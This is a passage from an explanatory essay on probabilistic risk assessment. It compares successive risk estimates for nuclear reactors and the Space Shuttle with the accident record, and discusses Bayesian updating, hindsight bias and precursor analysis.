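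The new figure may be optimistic. Without any seal leaks, the original mean would have been 15 percent of 340, or 51, so the contractor was assuming that the modifications would remove nearly all the risk from leaks. Elsewhere in its report, the Kouts committee warned that the effect of new seals would be hard to determine. The experts had disagreed so widely about seal failure that their combined distribution had two peaks.

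Repairs of this kind can also reduce the estimated risk more than they reduce the actual risk. Owners naturally start with the largest item in the assessment, which may be the largest partly because analysts overestimated it.

### Did the 1975 study understate its uncertainty?

In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under Harold Lewis, a University of California professor, to review the Reactor Safety Study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was fundamentally sound but that the study had generally greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities, so the true risk could be higher or lower than estimated. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and told its staff to avoid relying on the study. It reversed that policy after the Three Mile Island accident, which was of the type the study had rated most probable for a similar reactor.

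The 1990 intervals are not much wider than the 1975 ones, though one might expect them to be if Lewis's group was right. At Surry the 95th percentile was 5.8 times the median in 1975 and 5.6 times in 1990. At Peach Bottom the multiple rose from 4.5 to 6.8. Analysts may have learned enough to offset the extra sources of uncertainty they included in 1990, or the 1990 intervals may also have been too narrow.

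The Kouts committee gives some reasons to think the intervals were too narrow. The analysts relied mainly on one method for estimating human error, despite the wide spread of results in the Ispra exercise. They also left out most cases in which operators misread a situation and take a harmful action. The committee thought such errors might add as much risk as some equipment failures. At Zion, the interval reflected uncertainty about only six issues.

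A better test is whether the 1975 interval contains the value the 1990 model would give for the 1975 plant. At Surry, the rough recalculation gives 69 per million, well inside the 1975 interval of about 10 to 350. At Peach Bottom, the 1990 median falls below the 1975 interval, but this is weak evidence against the 1975 estimate because the plant had changed. Rasmussen, who sat on the Kouts committee, later said that the two studies agreed closely and that their uncertainty bands overlapped, which is true for Surry's total.

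The components of that total are less reassuring, because the 1975 study's rate for small leaks was a tenth of the later study's and other changes happened to offset the difference. The 1975 study also gave no number for the risk from earthquakes, which made up a large part of Surry's estimated risk in 1990.

Errors that cancel at one plant may not cancel at another. The 1975 study generalized from Surry and Peach Bottom to the whole American industry, and its industry-wide figure works out to 50 per million for each reactor. Zion's original estimate was nearly seven times that, mostly because of the seal failures. Lewis's criticism therefore holds up better for the industry-wide conclusions than for Surry.

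## The Space Shuttle, assessed before and after two accidents

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of its crews died. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when hot gas burned through the O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had punctured the heat-resistant panels on the front of one wing during launch.

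Before the first accident, between the two, and after the second, analysts estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle. NASA later ran its most complete risk model on the earliest version of the vehicle. The comparison of Surry and Peach Bottom includes no such calculation.

### Thirty years of estimates

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists most of the estimates in the table. The table also includes the managers' figure and lists the versions of the last model separately. Each figure is the chance of losing the vehicle or its crew on one flight.

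| Date | Study | Chance of loss | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–82 | J. H. Wiggins Company | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Launch |
| 1983 | Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | Launch, using the record of other rockets |
| 1985 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | One type of booster failure, later quoted for a whole flight |
| *1986* | *Challenger accident* | | |
| 1988 | Safety study for the Galileo probe | 1 in 78 | Launch until the crew releases the payload |
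| 1995 | Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) | 1 in 131 | Ascent, re-entry and landing, without meteoroids or orbital debris |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, with each part of the vehicle analysed separately |
| *2003* | *Columbia accident* | | |
| 2006 | NASA's full model | 1 in 67 | Lift-off to landing, without the improvements that followed Columbia |
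| 2009 | NASA's full model | 1 in 85 | Lift-off to landing, with those improvements, docking and some launch aborts |
| 2011 | NASA's full model | 1 in 90 | The last flights |

The 1 in 131 study, *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle* by Fragola, Maggio and colleagues, was published on 28 February 1995, according to NASA's record. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) date it to 1985 in a figure in the conference version of their paper, but to 1995 in the longer version. The 1985 date would wrongly suggest that NASA had a fairly sober estimate a year before Challenger.

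### Before Challenger

The early estimates differ by more than three orders of magnitude. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), they came from safety reviews for Galileo, a plutonium-carrying Jupiter probe that NASA planned to launch on the Shuttle. The Wiggins study found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract judged that the Shuttle's boosters would do much better and decided to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. At 1 in 1,000 each, the two boosters alone create a risk of 1 in 500 per flight, so the study's overall range, as the magazine reports it, is inconsistent with this assumption.

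In 1983 Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed the data for the Air Force. They objected that the Wiggins study had presented the launch records and then disregarded them, and put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100. Benjamin and colleagues give Weatherwax's overall figure as 1 in 35, at least 28 times the Wiggins estimate. Between the two studies the Shuttle had begun flying without a loss, which if anything should have lowered the figure. The disagreement was about whether the record of other rockets applied to the Shuttle.

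The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was first applied to individual failures. In its own 1985 analysis for Galileo, NASA's Johnson Space Center gave a fracture in a booster's case or joints a likelihood level defined as 1 in 100,000, or so unlikely that one could assume it would not happen. Even after the accident, NASA's chief engineer told a congressional committee that the actual risk was 1 in 100,000 and that this was also the design objective. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that if this were the risk for a whole flight, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. He attributed the estimates near 1 in 100 to working engineers.

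NASA had distrusted numerical risk estimates since the Apollo programme, when a General Electric study put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5 percent. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the Apollo analysts had used deliberately pessimistic values for the subsystems, which made the estimated total risk absurdly high. For the Shuttle, NASA relied mainly on lists of critical parts. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes how engineers sorted parts by the worst effect a failure could have, without estimating how likely the failure was.

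After Challenger, engineers reviewed these lists, and the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686. Much of the increase presumably came from closer scrutiny rather than from new dangerous parts.

### Three estimates between the accidents

The 1988 study for Galileo put the median at 1 in 78, with an uncertainty factor of two. SAIC's 1995 study reported a mean of 1 in 131 and a median of 1 in 145. *Risk Management Strategy*, from the National Academies Press, divides the mean into ascent and re-entry:

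1/219 + 1/326 = 1/131.

For ascent alone, the median was 1 in 248. In January 1996 the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, reported that the risk of a catastrophic accident had fallen from 1 in 78 to 1 in 248. The second figure was wrong for a whole flight, but it was the better one to compare with 1 in 78, because the 1988 study also covered only the early part of the flight. The estimate fell by more than two thirds on roughly the same scope, whereas comparing 1 in 78 with the whole-flight estimate of 1 in 145 would suggest a fall of a little under half.

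NASA's director of Shuttle operations credited improvements to the boosters and the Orbiter, the winged part that carries the crew. The redesigned booster joints cannot be the whole explanation, because NASA had already flown them when the 1988 study was finished, though its estimate may not have fully reflected them. FlightGlobal reported that by 1996 SAIC considered the boosters' nozzle and igniter joints more dangerous than the joint that had destroyed Challenger.

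The 1995 total also left out a large hazard. Small meteoroids and pieces of orbital debris can strike a Shuttle at several kilometres per second. NASA afterwards set a limit of 1 in 200 on the risk of losing a flight this way, and a mission at that limit would have a total risk of

1/219 + 1/326 + 1/200 = 1/79.

The actual risk may have been lower than the limit. If it was 1 in 400, the total would be 1 in 99. Including the hazard would have raised the 1995 estimate by between a third and two thirds, with no change to the Shuttle.

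The 1998 estimate of 1 in 234 was lower still, and Benjamin and colleagues note that the analysts did not integrate their analyses of the vehicle's parts. The estimate may have come from an internal NASA effort at about this time, described by Paté-Cornell and Dillon, in which one team modelled the Orbiter and another modelled the engines, boosters and external tank. Their software treated accident sequences as independent and could not properly represent common cause failures or outside events.

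Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned that such a model would miss links between systems, such as insulation from the external tank hitting the heat shield. One NASA centre managed the tank and another managed the heat-shield tiles. They published the warning two years before foam insulation from the tank destroyed Columbia.

### From 1 in 67 to 1 in 85

After the Columbia accident, NASA developed a risk model of the whole flight. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues compare two versions of it in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. The 2006 version gave a mean risk of 1 in 67, with an uncertainty interval from 1 in 100 to 1 in 45. The 2009 version gave 1 in 85, with an interval from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, so the two intervals overlap. Although the shuttle had returned to flight in 2005, the 2006 version did not yet include the improvements NASA had made after the accident, so it describes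 roughly the vehicle that flew in 2003.

Their list of the largest accident scenarios makes it possible to reconcile the assessments. The table shows their figures as losses per 10,000 flights, with "everything else" calculated by subtraction.

| Accident scenario | 2006 | 2009 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch debris hits the heat shield | 40.0 | 11.9 | −28.1 |
| Meteoroids or orbital debris hit the Orbiter | 31.3 | 36.1 | +4.9 |
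| Crew error during entry | 11.0 | 8.2 | −2.8 |
| Shaft seal breaks in a booster's power unit | 3.2 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| Cracked turbine wheel in an Orbiter power unit | not listed | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Common cause failure of the Orbiter's power units | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Main engine failure | 14.9 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Three scenarios that did not change | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Everything else | 38.2 | 31.6 | −6.6 |
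| Total | 149.3 | 117.6 | −31.6 |

Launch debris accounts for most of the fall in risk. Hamlin and colleagues attribute the 70 percent reduction in debris risk equally to less foam coming off the tank and to crews' new ability to inspect the heat shield in orbit and repair it or wait for rescue.

The estimates for the smaller risks changed for several reasons. New seals in the boosters' power units roughly halved the risk from those units. The estimate for crew error fell because analysts updated a generic figure with data from landings and simulators. The cracked turbine wheel joined the list because analysts decided their earlier probabilities were unsupported and replaced them with cautious ones. They had not yet accounted for inspections that would find such cracks, and they expected the item to drop off the list once they did.

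Four other scenarios fell out of the ten largest and into "everything else". Judging by their ranks, they account for at least two thirds of the fall in that row. Two of them dropped because crews had new capabilities. They could repair loose tiles, and they could use ballast to correct the vehicle's balance after a thruster failure. The other two dropped because of new analysis. Engineers re-examined a 1983 fire in the Orbiter's power units, and calculated that the Shuttle would usually survive if four of the bolts holding the boosters to the launch pad failed to release.

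The scope grew as well. The 2009 version added some aborted launches, which contributed less than 1 percent, and docking with the space station. It also assumed a flight of 11.4 days instead of nine. Hamlin and colleagues give no separate figures for docking or the longer flight, but both should have raised the total. Without them, the estimated risk would have fallen somewhat more.

Reconciling the assessments can also reveal errors in the published figures. In their text, Hamlin and colleagues give the shaft seal's earlier risk as 0.032 per flight, which is more than twice the 2006 total for all causes, so the 0.00032 in their table must be correct.

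The model also shows that "ascent risk" is ambiguous. In the 2006 version, failures that begin during ascent destroy 1 flight in 122, but only 1 in 270 breaks up during ascent. A Shuttle damaged at launch may reach orbit and break up on the way home, as Columbia did. Two studies of ascent risk could therefore differ by more than a factor of two just because only one counted such accidents.

### How Columbia moved the estimate both ways

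In the table, the estimated risk from meteoroids and orbital debris rises only from 31 to 36 losses per 10,000 flights, because two large changes largely offset each other. After Columbia, engineers re-evaluated how much damage the panels on the front of the wing could withstand and found them more vulnerable than they had assumed. This alone would have roughly doubled the estimate, to about 62, but the new ability to inspect, repair and rescue lowered it again. NASA had introduced these measures because of foam, but they worked just as well against a hole made by a meteoroid.

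This makes it possible to estimate the risk the 2009 model would have given for the Shuttle of 2003. Restoring the orbital debris risk to 62 losses per 10,000 flights adds 26 to the total, and restoring the launch debris risk to 40 adds 28. The total rises from 118 to about 172, or 1 loss in 58 flights. From that starting point, the risk fell by about 32 percent, compared with only 21 percent in the published totals. The estimate is rough because it ignores the smaller repairs and assumes that the 2006 figure for launch debris was right.

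Hamlin and colleagues also compare the model with the flight record. At the time, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, which they consider consistent with the model's estimate of 1 in 85. But the record is a weak check on the 2009 estimate, because that estimate describes the Shuttle after NASA had repaired the cause of each accident.

### Running the late model on the first flights

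Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, fully recalculated the Shuttle's past risk. She chose flights at which the design or operation had changed significantly and applied the current model to the Shuttle as it was on each flight, so her estimates differ only because the Shuttle changed.

According to these estimates, the risk on the early flights was about 1 in 10, though the published figures vary a little. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. Orr (2015) cites Hamlin's paper for 1 in 12 on the first flight. The ejection seats carried on the earliest flights may explain the difference. In the version Orr cites, at least one kind of accident counts only if the seats also fail to save the crew. Because the seats could save the crew but not the Shuttle,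 the estimated risk of losing the vehicle would be higher than that of losing the crew.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, rather than in the smooth decline that reliability engineers often expect as a system gains experience. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent, to roughly 1 in 17. Later reductions brought it to 1 in 90 by the last flights.

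Some changes increased the risk. In the late 1990s NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon when applying foam to the tank. More debris then struck the Orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent starting with STS-88, which flew in 1998. No accident drew attention to the increase at the time, and the unpublished analysis from that year produced the lowest of the detailed estimates.

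The changes after Columbia reduced the risk by about 35 percent, close to the 32 percent in the rough calculation above. A rise of 80 percent followed by a fall of 35 percent leaves the risk 17 percent higher than it started (1.8 × 0.65 = 1.17). On those two figures alone, the changes did not fully offset the effect of the new foam process, although other upgrades may have made up the difference.

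### The size of the underappreciated risk

Comparing Hamlin's early figures with the estimates of the time mixes two errors. Some early estimates were low because they were crude, but even a thorough PRA would have been low because of underappreciated risk. Benjamin and colleagues tried to isolate the second error by removing the lessons of the two accidents from Hamlin's model.

They changed two items, booster failure and launch debris, to the much lower values that the model gives for the later Shuttle. This lowers the total risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The ratio of the two figures, 3.5, is their estimate of the effect of underappreciated risk. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the ratio was about five. The true risk was then about 1 in 10, and by this reckoning a detailed PRA would have given about 1 in 50. Before the 87th flight the ratio was still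 about three. NASA had repaired the boosters by then, so most of the remaining underappreciated risk presumably came from foam.

Benjamin and colleagues call these dangers underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that O-rings could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the Orbiter. They rated both risks too low, partly because earlier flights had returned safely.

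The calculation requires a guess about what a hypothetical team would have concluded in 1981 or 1986. Using late values assumes that this team would have rated the original boosters as highly as later analysts rated the redesigned ones. A more optimistic team would not have changed the result much, because the two substituted values together make up only about 7 percent of the 1 in 42. A team that trusted the record of other rockets could have come much closer to the truth. Weatherwax relied on that record in 1983, and his estimate of 1 in 35 is about 3.5 times too low by Hamlin's estimate, rather than five times.

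Rockets with many failures provide a check that doesn't require reconstructing a risk model. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of nineteen launch systems first flown between 1957 and 1998. Among the fifteen with at least five launches, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, four times the rate of about 7 percent for all launches in the whole group. They report a similar factor for power reactors. Underappreciated risk accounts for only part of the higher early failure rate, because engineers also replaced parts they had known to be weak. The Shuttle had no failures in its first five flights, so a single system's early record may be uninformative.

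They suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, serious time pressure and managers who do not put safety first, the margin is about four times the calculated risk, making the total five times as high. The margin falls to zero after about 125 flights if the failure rate has levelled off. Columbia was lost on the Shuttle's 113th flight, so a mature system can still have a large underappreciated risk after nearly 125 flights.

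Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, offer another explanation for the low estimates. They argue that PRAs count component failures, while most launch failures start with human mistakes such as inadequate testing. Their evidence is over fifty failures that two of them had reviewed, and they classified the causes by their own judgement. Human error played a part in both Shuttle accidents, but leaving out human causes cannot explain why the 1995 study also omitted orbital debris, a physical hazard.

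### Does hindsight exaggerate the early risk?

A model built after two accidents may give too much weight to the causes of those accidents. If the boosters' true failure rate was one in 200 flights and the loss of Challenger was bad luck, analysts who studied the accident would probably still have concluded that the joint was much more dangerous than that. They could not have repeated the first 25 missions to check their estimate.

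The flight record allows a rough test. Nine flights at 1 in 9 and sixteen at 1 in 10 give

9/9 + 16/10 = 2.6 expected losses.

NASA lost one Shuttle in those 25 flights. With these risks, the chance of losing one or none was about 25 percent, so the outcome was lucky, but not remarkably so. Even if each of the other 110 flights had carried the final risk of 1 in 90, the expected number of losses over all 135 flights would be 3.8. NASA lost two, and the chance of losing two or fewer would again be about 25 percent. By Hamlin's figures, many of those 110 flights were riskier than 1 in 90, so the true chance must have been smaller.

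The record therefore slightly favours the objection. A constant risk of 1 in 50 would make 24 safe flights followed by a loss about one and a half times as probable as a risk of 1 in 10 would, but that difference is too small to choose between them. The record does rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 for practical purposes, since that risk would make the same sequence about 800 times less probable than 1 in 10 would.

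Near misses are better evidence for a high early risk, because they do not depend on whether a particular flight ended badly. The original design did not allow for O-ring erosion, but it had occurred on flight after flight before Challenger. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan showing that the near misses before the accident could have indicated a much higher failure probability. Hindsight can also make risk estimates too low. Hamlin's model includes only dangers that analysts had recognised by 2011, so every point on her curve omits any that remained undetected.

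Analysts could have known early on that the Shuttle's risk was far above 1 in 100,000, and some did. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time", but that is true only of the precise figure. It is less clear whether analysts could have foreseen the loss of Columbia. In the early 1990s a study of the tiles on the Orbiter's underside attributed about 10 percent of the Shuttle's risk to them and noted that debris, probably from the tank's insulation, had knocked one off. The analysts had identified the right mechanism, but the foam that destroyed Columbia hit the wing's front panels, which are not tiles.

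## Reactor accident rates after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, too few flights to settle how dangerous the vehicle was. Nuclear power plants have operated for far longer but have had almost as few disasters. By 2014, according to Benjamin and colleagues, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Cores had melted in three accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is 1 accident per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted 1 per 20,000.

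At the predicted rate, 15,000 reactor-years would bring 0.75 accidents on average. By the Poisson formula, the chance of three or more was

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2) = 0.04.

A 4 percent chance suggests that the prediction was too low but does not prove it. The prediction was also meant for American reactors. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count about 4,300 reactor-years in the United States in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened there. The 1975 rate implies 0.2 expected accidents in that time and a 19 percent chance of at least one, so the American record alone gives little reason to reject it.

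### What the models had left out

The control room at Three Mile Island lacked adequate equipment for diagnosing the accident. Rasmussen's team had not allowed for this when estimating how often emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core. At Chernobyl the operators set off the accident by taking harmful actions, known as errors of commission, which the risk analyses of the time did not cover.

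At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at one site. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) point out in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that plant models usually treat each reactor on its own, in otherwise ideal surroundings. These models therefore miss much of what happens when one hazard strikes a whole region. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) report in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* that evidence of earlier tsunami waves above 10 metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, but neither the operator nor the regulator acted on it.

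Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima, of the three accidents, to a known risk, though they accept that others would call the risk underappreciated. On this count, known risks caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 study's prediction of 1 in 20,000. This comparison favors the study because it leaves out the two accidents whose causes the study missed, and both belong in any estimate of how often cores melt.

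### How far one accident should move an estimate

Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to update an earlier estimate after new accidents. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible accident rates. They then give more weight to the rates that make the observed record more probable. This produces an updated distribution, called the posterior.

For accidents that follow the Poisson model, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a shape *a* and an exposure *b*, and its mean is a/b. An analyst who adopts it reasons as if she had already seen *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. After *n* real accidents in *T* reactor-years, the new mean is

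(a + n) / (b + T).

Suppose two analysts start from the 1975 prediction of 50 accidents per million reactor-years. One has little confidence in it and chooses a shape of 0.5, which makes b equal to 10,000. The other trusts it more and chooses a shape of 5, which makes b equal to 100,000. Both then learn of three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years. The table gives their estimates per million reactor-years, with 90 percent intervals.

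| | Weak prior (shape 0.5) | Strong prior (shape 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean before the accidents | 50 | 50 |
| Interval before | 0.2 to 192 | 20 to 92 |
| Mean after the accidents | 140 | 70 |
| Interval after | 43 to 281 | 35 to 114 |

The two analysts began with the same mean and saw the same accidents, but one now estimates twice the risk that the other does. They disagree because they trusted the plant models to different degrees before the accidents, not because either made an arithmetic error.

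The formula also gives the effect of a single accident. If *n* accidents have already occurred, the next one multiplies the estimate by (a + n + 1)/(a + n). With the weak prior, the first accident triples the estimate and the third raises it by 40 percent. With the strong prior, the first raises it by 20 percent and the third by 14 percent. (The accident-free years in between pull both estimates down.)

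The accident record can't show which analyst chose the better prior, because the probability of exactly three melts in 15,000 reactor-years is 4.3 percent under the weak prior and 3.9 percent under the strong one. But the 1975 study suggested an upper bound of 300 per million reactor-years, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note, and even the weak prior puts its 95th percentile lower than that. At that upper bound, the expected number of melts would have been 4.5, compared with the three that occurred. An analyst who took the study's own range seriously should therefore have chosen something closer to the weak prior and revised the estimate a long way after the accidents. Published intervals also tend to be too narrow, which is another reason to make that choice.

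### Estimates made just after an accident

Benjamin and colleagues argue that the risk in the early years was higher than the long-run average suggests. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the 1975 prediction. They conclude that the total risk at the time of the study was probably 4 to 10 times as high as predicted.

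The upper figure is inflated because the counting stops at about the time of an accident. Suppose many industries had the same constant accident rate λ, and each reassessed its risk immediately after its second accident. In some, the second accident would come early by chance, and dividing two by a short time would give a very high rate. In others it would come late and the estimate would be too low, but no estimate can fall below zero, so the average estimate would be higher than λ.

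The size of the bias follows from the distribution of *T*, the operating time up to the nth accident. This is a gamma distribution with shape n and rate λ, for which the average of 1/T is λ/(n − 1) when n is at least 2. The average of the usual estimate, n/T, is therefore

λ × n/(n − 1).

On average, n/T gives twice the true rate after two accidents and one and a half times the true rate after three. Using (n − 1)/T instead removes this bias. It leaves out the accident that prompted the reassessment but keeps the operating time that led up to it. After a first accident, the corrected formula gives a useless estimate of zero, and the uncorrected one has an infinite average.

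With this correction, two melts in 4,000 reactor-years give a rate of 1 in 4,000, five times the 1975 prediction instead of ten. Three melts in 15,000 reactor-years give 1 in 7,500, or 2.7 times the prediction instead of four. The second correction is slightly too large because Benjamin and colleagues wrote three years after Fukushima, and accident-free time after an accident reduces the bias. A fairer range is roughly three to five times the prediction. The 4 percent chance calculated earlier needs no correction, because having three or more accidents within 15,000 reactor-years is the same event as the third accident occurring within that time.

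The correction is also unnecessary in the Bayesian formula. The relative support that a record of *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years gives to different accident rates is the same whether the analysts chose the end date in advance or ended the record because an accident happened. But the correction can be left out only if they use the prior they would have used before the accident. If an analyst changes her prior to put less trust in the plant models because of a meltdown, she counts the meltdown twice, once in the prior and once in the record.

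### Four answers for Fukushima

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque calculated how much Fukushima should have changed the estimated rate of core melts. They used a list of ten accidents since 1959, which includes partial melts and early experimental reactors, and counted Fukushima as one accident rather than three. They fitted four statistical models to the same data. The table gives the rates per million reactor-years.

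| Model | Without Fukushima (2010) | With Fukushima (2011) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | 618 | 667 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, with a prior from plant models | 407 | 439 | 1.08 |
| Rate with a steady trend | 9.7 | 32 | 3.3 |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 44 | 1,954 | 44 |

In the first model, Fukushima is the tenth accident, so it hardly changes the estimated accident rate. The second model adds a gamma prior equivalent to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, based on the average core damage frequency of the five plants in NUREG-1150. The prior lowers both estimates but has little influence, because it adds only one hypothetical accident to the ten observed.

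Both models give the same weight to a reactor in 1959 and a reactor in 2011. The third model lets the accident rate change steadily over time, and its best fit is a fall of 11 percent a year. By 2010 the estimate falls to about 10 per million, in line with recent plant models. An accident as late as Fukushima is therefore unexpected under this model, and including it more than triples the final estimate.

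The fourth model multiplies the weight of all past evidence by a constant factor each year, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated from the data as 0.814. By 2010, an accident in 1989, the last on their list before Fukushima, had only about 1 percent of its original weight. The 2010 estimate therefore depends almost entirely on two decades without a core melt, and adding Fukushima multiplies it by 44. In their abstract, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report a tenfold increase, which doesn't match the rates they list.

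The highest estimate, 1,954 core melts per million reactor-years, is hard to believe. It implies 0.85 core melts a year among the world's 433 reactors, but the same list has none between 1989 and 2011. With no further accidents and a constant number of reactors, the estimate would fall by about 19 percent a year and return to its 2010 level after about 18 years, even if no reactor became safer.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase in the estimated accident rate by arguing that Fukushima showed that other plants are probably also in hazardous places, have not been improved to match newer evidence, and have weak regulators. This is a good reason to raise the estimate for such plants, but it does not establish by how much. They also report that a statistical test rejects the assumption that accidents are independent. The test shows only that older accidents are a poor guide to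 the present rate, which would also be true if accidents were independent and reactors had become safer.

### Do plant models understate the risk?

*Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) illustrates the disagreement with a fleet of 400 reactors, which would have a major accident every 25 years based on past events but every 2,500 years based on plant models.

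Some of this gap depends on what people count. If Fukushima counts as one event, there were three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, or 200 per million. If its three reactors count separately, there were five, or 330 per million. The longer list that includes experimental reactors gives 667 per million. Plant models estimate the risk for one reactor, which is an argument for counting reactors separately. But the three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, and the Poisson formula assumes independent events.

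Escobar Rangel and Lévêque describe a June 2011 French newspaper article in which Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche divided four destroyed reactors by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. The result was 1.2, and they concluded that Europe was certain to have an accident. But 1.2 is the expected number of accidents, which corresponds to a 71 percent chance of at least one. That chance drops to 46 percent if Fukushima counts as one accident rather than three.

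Sornette and colleagues argue that the plant models underestimate accident rates. Even at 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, the upper end of the models' usual range, about one such accident would be expected in the history of nuclear power, but there have been three to five. The models imply about 0.1 large radioactive releases, but there have been two to four. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that such small numbers are unreliable, so they also compare the models with a list of 99 events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. They conclude that the models underestimate the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by about a factor of 100.

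Their explanation is that failures cascade. Suppose each stage of an accident has a 20 percent chance of leading to another, and each new stage multiplies the damage by ten. Accidents ten times as costly are then one-fifth as common, so very large losses are far from negligible. These figures are illustrative, but they produce about the same distribution of losses that Sornette and colleagues found. If analysts miss some of the ways one failure can cause another, their estimates will be furthest off for the worst accidents.

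In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) extend the list to 174 events. They estimate a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, and of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". They also write that statistical studies have almost universally found that plant models dramatically underestimate the risk.

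However, these lists and plant models measure different things. The 2015 list covers mines, transport and enrichment plants as well as reactors, and it measures cost. An event at a reactor can be expensive without damaging the core. The cost comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the models than the count of core melts, even though it includes more events.

Wheatley and colleagues also set out specialists' replies. Many plant models cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so they can be expected to give lower figures than the record of all accidents. Reactors also differ from one another, and the industry changed them after each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants received full control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and their own risk models. Critics of pooling therefore conclude that the accident count does not represent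 today's reactors.

Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of costly events per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, with a significant drop after Chernobyl, so an estimate that assumes a constant rate must overstate the present risk of such events. The median loss also fell, from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterward, but extreme losses made up a larger share of events.

The reply about scope explains why the models' totals are low, but a total that leaves out tsunamis is still too low for anyone who wants the whole risk. The argument from repairs depends on what the repairs fixed. If they removed only the causes that had already produced an accident, plants may still contain causes that nobody has modelled. Each of the three accidents exposed a different omission, which suggests that unmodelled causes still remained in 2011. The fall in the overall event rate, however,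 suggests that the industry did more than prevent repeats. A pooled count is a poor estimate of the risk at any particular plant, but it is useful evidence of how much plant models tend to leave out.

### Learning without waiting for accidents

Because reactor accidents are rare, analysts can use precursors, which are real events that could have led to core damage. They locate each event in the plant's risk model and calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the rest of the accident sequence would have followed. To estimate the core damage frequency of a group of plants, they add these probabilities over all the precursors and divide by the reactor-years of operation.

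Suppose that in ten years the small system's initiating event happens three times instead of the expected once, and that the barrier, which fails 1 time in 100, holds each time. The precursor estimate is

3 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.003 accidents a year,

three times the original estimate, although there has been no accident. A Bayesian analyst would move less far, because three events might be bad luck.

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in summer 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). One of the programme's most serious recent cases happened at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020, when a severe windstorm cut off the plant's outside power. In *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, Hunter (2021) calculated a conditional core damage probability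 of 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Averaged over roughly 95 American reactors, the storm adds about 8 per million reactor-years to that year's estimated rate of core damage. Plant models often put a reactor's total yearly risk of core damage at 10 to 100 per million.

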